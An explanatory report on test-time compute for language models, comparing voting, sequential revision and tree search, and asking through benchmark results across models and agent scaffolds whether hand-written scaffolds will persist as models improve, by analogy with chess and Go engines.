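| GPT-4o, one answer | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% |
| R1, one answer | 79.8% |
| R1, majority vote | 86.7% |
| R1, at least one of 64 answers correct | 90.0% |

Voting works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, so it cannot help on a problem where the model nearly always makes the same mistake. Long reasoning clearly did better in this comparison, but R1 and GPT-4o are different models, so the result reflects R1's training as well as the length of its answers. A token may also take more computation to produce with one model than with the other.

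The last three rows use a single model and show that the methods can be combined. R1 sometimes follows a wrong idea to the end, and a fresh attempt may avoid it. Voting helped a smaller model even more. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 rose from 55.5% to 83.3% with 64 votes, above the 72.6% that the 32-billion-parameter version scored with one answer. But if both models write answers of similar length, 64 runs of the smaller one take about 14 times as much computation as one run of the larger.

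Asking a model to improve its own answer usually works less well than asking it to start again. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared answers generated independently with answers generated in sequence, where the model saw one or more of its previous attempts. They tested several models, including Gemini 2.5, on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and on 167 programming problems. Independent sampling did better when both methods generated the same number of solutions.

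The gap remained, and sometimes widened, even when a perfect judge picked the best answer from each group, so the method of choosing among the answers was not the main reason for it. Longer input was not the cause either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the programming problems stayed between 61% and 63% with as many as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code added.

Gu and colleagues mainly blame a lack of exploration. Models that saw an earlier answer tended to repeat it. On one AIME question whose answer was 735, a model answered 147 twice in a row with nearly the same argument. In a programming task, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same failing program three times, despite receiving the error message after each attempt. A chain of revisions has no equivalent of the bonus in AlphaZero's selection rule that pushes the search towards neglected moves.

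The comparison did not control for computation. The models wrote much less reasoning when they could see an earlier answer, sometimes under 2,000 tokens, so each independent solution used more computation. Part of the advantage of independent sampling may come from that extra reasoning.

Among methods that build a tree, the choice depends on whether computation or time is scarcer. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions and extends them all at once. MCTS uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. According to *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), MCTS wastes less computation but takes longer, because its simulations have to wait for one another. Schultz and colleagues had the same problem with MAV. They ran 16 simulations in parallel to save time, but MAV always played better with smaller batches.

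For problems in ordinary language, the evidence favours a model trained to reason at length, with independent samples added if there is enough compute. Tree search has worked best where a program can check each step, as in board games and Lean. None of these experiments compares all three methods on a strong reasoning model with equal compute, so tree search could still be better for some problems in ordinary language.

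### How the mathematics systems of 2026 explored

In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. It published the proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), together with a version that Lean can check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that can each work on a task over many steps.

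According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and they reached the Navier–Stokes result after about 88 hours. Another model, GPT‑6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* (2026), describes the work as parallel reasoning in a loop of construction, correction and verification.

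The source of the main idea is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says information about their work had reached OpenAI before the company sent its first prompt. OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data. Because of this dispute, the number of agents is poor evidence of how much exploration the discovery required.

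Anthropic has used a system in which copies of its Claude Mythos model share ideas. According to The Decoder, the copies first work on a problem in isolation. One copy then summarises their approaches and passes the summary to new copies, which again work independently. With this system, Mythos also disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an OpenAI model had disproved first, and it often took a different route. Working in isolation first keeps the attempts varied, and the summary lets later copies build on them, which purely independent sampling does not allow.

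In another project, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. After a second prompt, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. This work produced a new lower bound related to the zeta function but did not prove the hypothesis. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Coordination may explain the better result, but the second attempt also explored each idea in much more depth, and Anthropic's account does not separate the two effects.

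## The argument from game engines to agent scaffolds

Agents built on language models also depend on code that people write by hand, the scaffold, which many developers call a harness. Some developers expect better models to make most of this code unnecessary. The history of game engines suggests an argument against them:

1. Explicit search stayed in the strongest game programs because it added strength that training had not absorbed into the network.
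2. Agent scaffolds do a similar job for language models.
3. Some scaffolding will therefore remain useful as models improve.

### Can training absorb a scaffold?

The first premise holds for chess and Go so far. Search still made AlphaGo Zero and Leela much stronger, although their networks had learned from search. The premise fails for Hex on a 9×9 board, where the best networks played perfectly without search. Chess is a contest, so better calculation keeps helping as opponents improve. Many agent tasks instead have a fixed standard for success. Once a model can reliably fix a certain kind of bug in one attempt, a scaffold that makes several attempts no longer helps.

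Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a network can be trained to do the work of its scaffold. They trained small networks to write correctly nested brackets and to solve Sokoban puzzles, then put each network inside a search program that could abandon bad lines. They recorded the searches as text and trained another network of the same size (0.68 million parameters) to reproduce them without the program. The new network never did as well as the original network with search, however much data or training they gave it.

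Larger networks did catch up with the smaller network that used search, and the largest overtook it. A network of the original size could also match a simpler scaffold, at least on the kind of brackets it had trained on. That scaffold only deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error. In a separate arithmetic task, a network caught up by writing out more intermediate steps.

A 1.7-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on competition mathematics. A scaffold that arranged 85 calls to the model in a tree, with some calls proposing solutions and others combining them, scored 43.6%. The same model, trained to reproduce the whole process in one pass, levelled off near 36%. The gap disappeared with a 4-billion-parameter model.

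Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Suppose a network can only detect whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A short program can call the network repeatedly, keep a list of the towns reached so far, and determine whether any route connects two distant towns. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for every map in a single pass, or even with a short chain of reasoning. The theorem does not cover the long chains of reasoning that current reasoning models use.

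The first premise therefore needs a qualification. A model may be unable to absorb everything that a good search adds, but a larger model, or one that reasons for longer, may be able to. Developers can then put the better model in a scaffold too. This kept working in chess, where Leela still gained from search after each improvement to its network.

### What the parts of a scaffold resemble

The second premise treats a scaffold as a single thing, but its parts do very different jobs.

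| Part of the scaffold | Closest part of a game program |
|---|---|
| Proposing several candidates and keeping the best | Search |
| Checking with tests or a proof checker | The rules that determine the result |
| Checking by asking the model | Learned evaluation |
| Retrying from an earlier state | Search |
| Retrying from wherever the error left things | None: the game simply continues |
| Memory | None: the board shows nearly everything |
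| Tool loop | None: it only carries moves to the board |
| Fixed workflow | Hand-written evaluation or an opening book |
| Role prompts | Hand-written evaluation |

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Triframe, one of the scaffolds closest to search. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it in many of its tests. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more compare and rate them. Triframe carries out only the action with the highest rating. But the copies rate each action without seeing its result, much as the ChessBench transformer scores a move, so Triframe never builds a search tree.

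Checking is much more reliable when something outside the model judges the result. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in six coding scaffolds and found that many failures came at the end, when an agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. Of the 192 responses they examined to error messages and other signs of failure, the models started 180 without prompting from the scaffold, so most retrying no longer depends on hand-written rules.

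Memory and tool loops have a reason to last that does not depend on the analogy with chess. A language model only produces text, so some program has to execute its commands. If a task involves more files and messages than the model can read at once, something also has to select what it sees, though the model may take over that selection.

Fixed workflows and role prompts are the parts of a scaffold that critics most often compare to the hand-written evaluation that Stockfish dropped. A workflow might make an agent plan, write and review in that order, and a role prompt might tell one copy of the model to act as a tester. *The bitter lesson for harness builders*, a developer's blog post, likens these roles and steps to the chess knowledge that programmers once wrote into evaluation functions. Raykar (2025), a software developer, argues that some of these methods were necessary for weaker models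 but may now hinder better ones.

A hand-written agent workflow resembles a hand-written evaluation function in that both put people's knowledge of a task into fixed code. But a workflow determines what happens next rather than scoring positions, so it is at least as similar to Stockfish's pruning rules, which are also hand-written and still in use.

### Rules, undoing and the cost of a trial

Search works well in chess because the program has the exact rules, can take back any move it tries, gets a clear result at the end of a game and can simulate moves with little computation. Agents often lack all of these advantages. For example, no rules determine how a customer will answer an agent's email, and the agent cannot unsend it.

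Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm and now works at OpenAI, discussed this problem in Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. A robot can simulate a movement, see that it would break something and decide against it, but it cannot take the movement back once it has broken the thing. Brown would likewise let a model use a tool to check whether a chess move is legal, but would not let it play an illegal move and then try again.

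Exploring many continuations also costs more for an agent than for a game engine. In Stratego, Ataraxos simulated 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each in 1.26 seconds. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the best combination that Li and colleagues tested made about 41 model calls and cost $4.66 per task. A thousand attempts at one task would cost $4,660. An agent could instead use a model to predict the results of its actions, which is cheaper, but prediction errors can accumulate, as they did in MuZero's longer searches.

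Programming is much closer to a game. An agent can work on a copy of the files, run the tests and restore the old version if they fail. But tests cover only some cases, so code can pass them and still be wrong. Formal proof is closer still, because Lean checks every step. Search-like scaffolds have also done well in mathematics more generally. According to Gai and colleagues, early systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad were simple loops that kept a set of candidate solutions, extended them and sometimes discarded those that failed verification.

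The second premise is therefore most convincing when a scaffold generates candidates and an outside program checks them. It has little bearing on an agent that negotiates with people or operates machinery.

### The bitter lesson

Arguments against scaffolds usually start from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, observes that building human knowledge into an AI system always helps in the short term, but that in the long run progress levels off and the knowledge can even get in the way. Breakthroughs come instead from methods that can use ever more computation, and he names search and learning as two that seem to scale without limit.

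Sutton's essay therefore counts against some scaffolds but not all of them. A loop that generates and checks more candidates when given more computing power is a form of search. A workflow with three fixed steps can't use extra computation this way, so Sutton's reasoning counts against it. The same reasoning fits Stockfish's switch from a hand-written evaluation to a trained network.

Stockfish's search fits less well. People devised its rules for searching some lines less deeply and skipping others, and some of those rules, such as null-move pruning, depend on knowledge of chess. Leela's search contains much less chess knowledge, but Leela has lost every recent superfinal against Stockfish.

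One reply is that these rules will also be dropped eventually, since the essay is about the long run. Another is that they help the program use its computation well, whereas the old evaluation was a fixed judgement that extra computation could not improve. The second reply seems to fit the record so far better, but it makes the lesson harder to apply, because developers could defend many workflows in the same way.

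How developers test hand-written rules may matter more than the fact that people wrote them. Stockfish's developers used match results both to choose search rules and to decide when to drop the old evaluation. Agent developers often work differently. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), for example, recommends engineering a permanent fix for every mistake an agent makes. Unless developers retest those fixes with each new model, they will not know which ones still help.

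### Predictions about scaffolds

Brown's best-known programs depended on search, yet Brown expects most scaffolds to disappear. In the Latent Space interview, Brown said that "the ideal harness is no harness" and called harnesses a crutch. The main evidence was the arrival of reasoning models. Developers had built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to make it reason, but a reasoning model could do the same when given only the question, and the extra structure often made it worse. Brown expected scaffolds around reasoning models to become unnecessary too, and advised developers not to spend six months building something they might have to throw out six months later.

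In this example, the extra computation remained after the hand-written procedure disappeared. A reasoning model still computes for a long time before answering a hard question, so it is more like MAV, the DeepMind model that learned to write out its own search tree, than like a chess network that plays its first choice.

A year later, in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown described a case where a scaffold could have helped. After an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, other people found that the public model GPT-5.5 could also reach the disproof if someone asked it to list possible approaches and then told it to pursue a promising one. Brown thinks a general scaffold could have tried every approach on the list, and his rough guess at the cost is between $1,000 and $100,000. The people guiding GPT-5.5 already knew that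 a disproof existed, so this is weaker evidence than a new discovery would be.

Brown also estimated that each new model makes such a result perhaps 10 to 100 times cheaper. A scaffold may therefore be most useful on problems just beyond what a model can solve alone, and those problems change with every release. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) similarly report that OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and its Olympiad model for hours, while scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks.

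Others go further than Brown. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all retry rules, memory management and stopping rules. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, expects models to keep absorbing these functions until the scaffold mainly helps the model communicate with people.

*Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) predicts nearly the opposite. Zhang thinks developers greatly underuse today's networks, and that "language model" will soon mean a network together with its scaffold. Zhang's own design lets a network call itself from a programming environment, so it can handle inputs far too long to read at once. The design prescribes no steps for particular tasks, and Zhang wants to train networks to use it.

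Hans Gundlach, Zachary Brown and colleagues also expect scaffolds to stay important or become more important, though they present this only as their personal view. They also speculate that scaffolds could strengthen the largest AI companies, since a company can train a model inside its own scaffold and then adapt the scaffold to the model. Stockfish's developers did something similar when they retuned its search to suit the new network. Gundlach and colleagues' data cannot show whether agent developers already benefit from adapting models and scaffolds to each other.

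### The same model in different scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can change a model's score a great deal. Li and colleagues gave each combination the same 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | 11.1% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 28.6% |
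| Model developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | Not tested |

Claude beat GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in PI. With so few tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but Claude's drop from 36 solved tasks to 19 is too large to dismiss.

The causes Li and colleagues identified have little to do with search. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT did well with PI because it usually set its own time limits. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was resending an edit with a missing part.

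Other studies, which tested different kinds of tasks, found effects of very different sizes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions that require web browsing and file reading. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tests long tasks in several languages, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results on software repair. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks.

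| Model | Scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 56% | 84% | Starace |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 69.8% | 92.3% | *PolyWorkBench* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 34% | 68% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 38% | 46% | Vats and Golev |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 48% | 50% | Vats and Golev |

Starace's experiment comes closest to testing a search-like part. ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, scored lowest. A scaffold with separate calls for planning, acting and rating progress scored highest, 28 points above ReAct when runs affected by a software fault are left out and 14 points above it when they are counted as failures. But a scaffold that only planned before acting helped Opus about as much, so rating does not explain the gain. ReAct also had different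 tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have supplied some of the planning.

In some tests, the scaffold hardly affects the score but greatly affects the cost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. But Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Vats and Golev found that the most expensive scaffold cost about 40 times as much as the cheapest.

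More elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a result in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. METR compared its general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models, and found no significant difference. Early measurements also suggested that Triframe's extra proposals and ratings helped GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

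These studies compare whole scaffolds. None of them adds search to an otherwise unchanged agent, which is what the Modicum experiment did in poker. The comparisons therefore show that scaffolds matter, but not that the search-like parts are the reason.

### The same scaffold with better models

If models are taking over work that scaffolds used to do, the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports some evidence of this in software repair. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, the second range covers only three scaffolds, compared with at least six in the first, and it doesn't include the scaffold that scored lowest in the first. Some of the narrowing may therefore be due to which scaffolds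 people still used.

The controlled comparisons give less support. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, this held for Anthropic's three models once the faulty runs were excluded, but on the harder ones the strongest model, Opus, had the largest gap between scaffolds. In *PolyWorkBench*, the gap was 18.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22.5 for the newer Opus 4.8, but less than a point for GLM-5.1. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, also describes performance as robust across scaffolds. Sensitivity to the scaffold may therefore depend on a model's training as well as its capability.

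Better models have raised scores within a single scaffold. According to the survey, the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5. METR's measurements cover a longer period and track a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. AI Engineer (2025) gives approximate horizons of 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for o1-preview. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

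METR made most of its measurements with ReAct, Triframe or an earlier scaffold much like ReAct, so new scaffolds cannot account for most of a fortyfold increase. The simple loop of acting and reading the result stayed in use throughout, outlasting many designs that were more elaborate. But it is a tool loop rather than a search, so its continued use does little to support the analogy with game engines.
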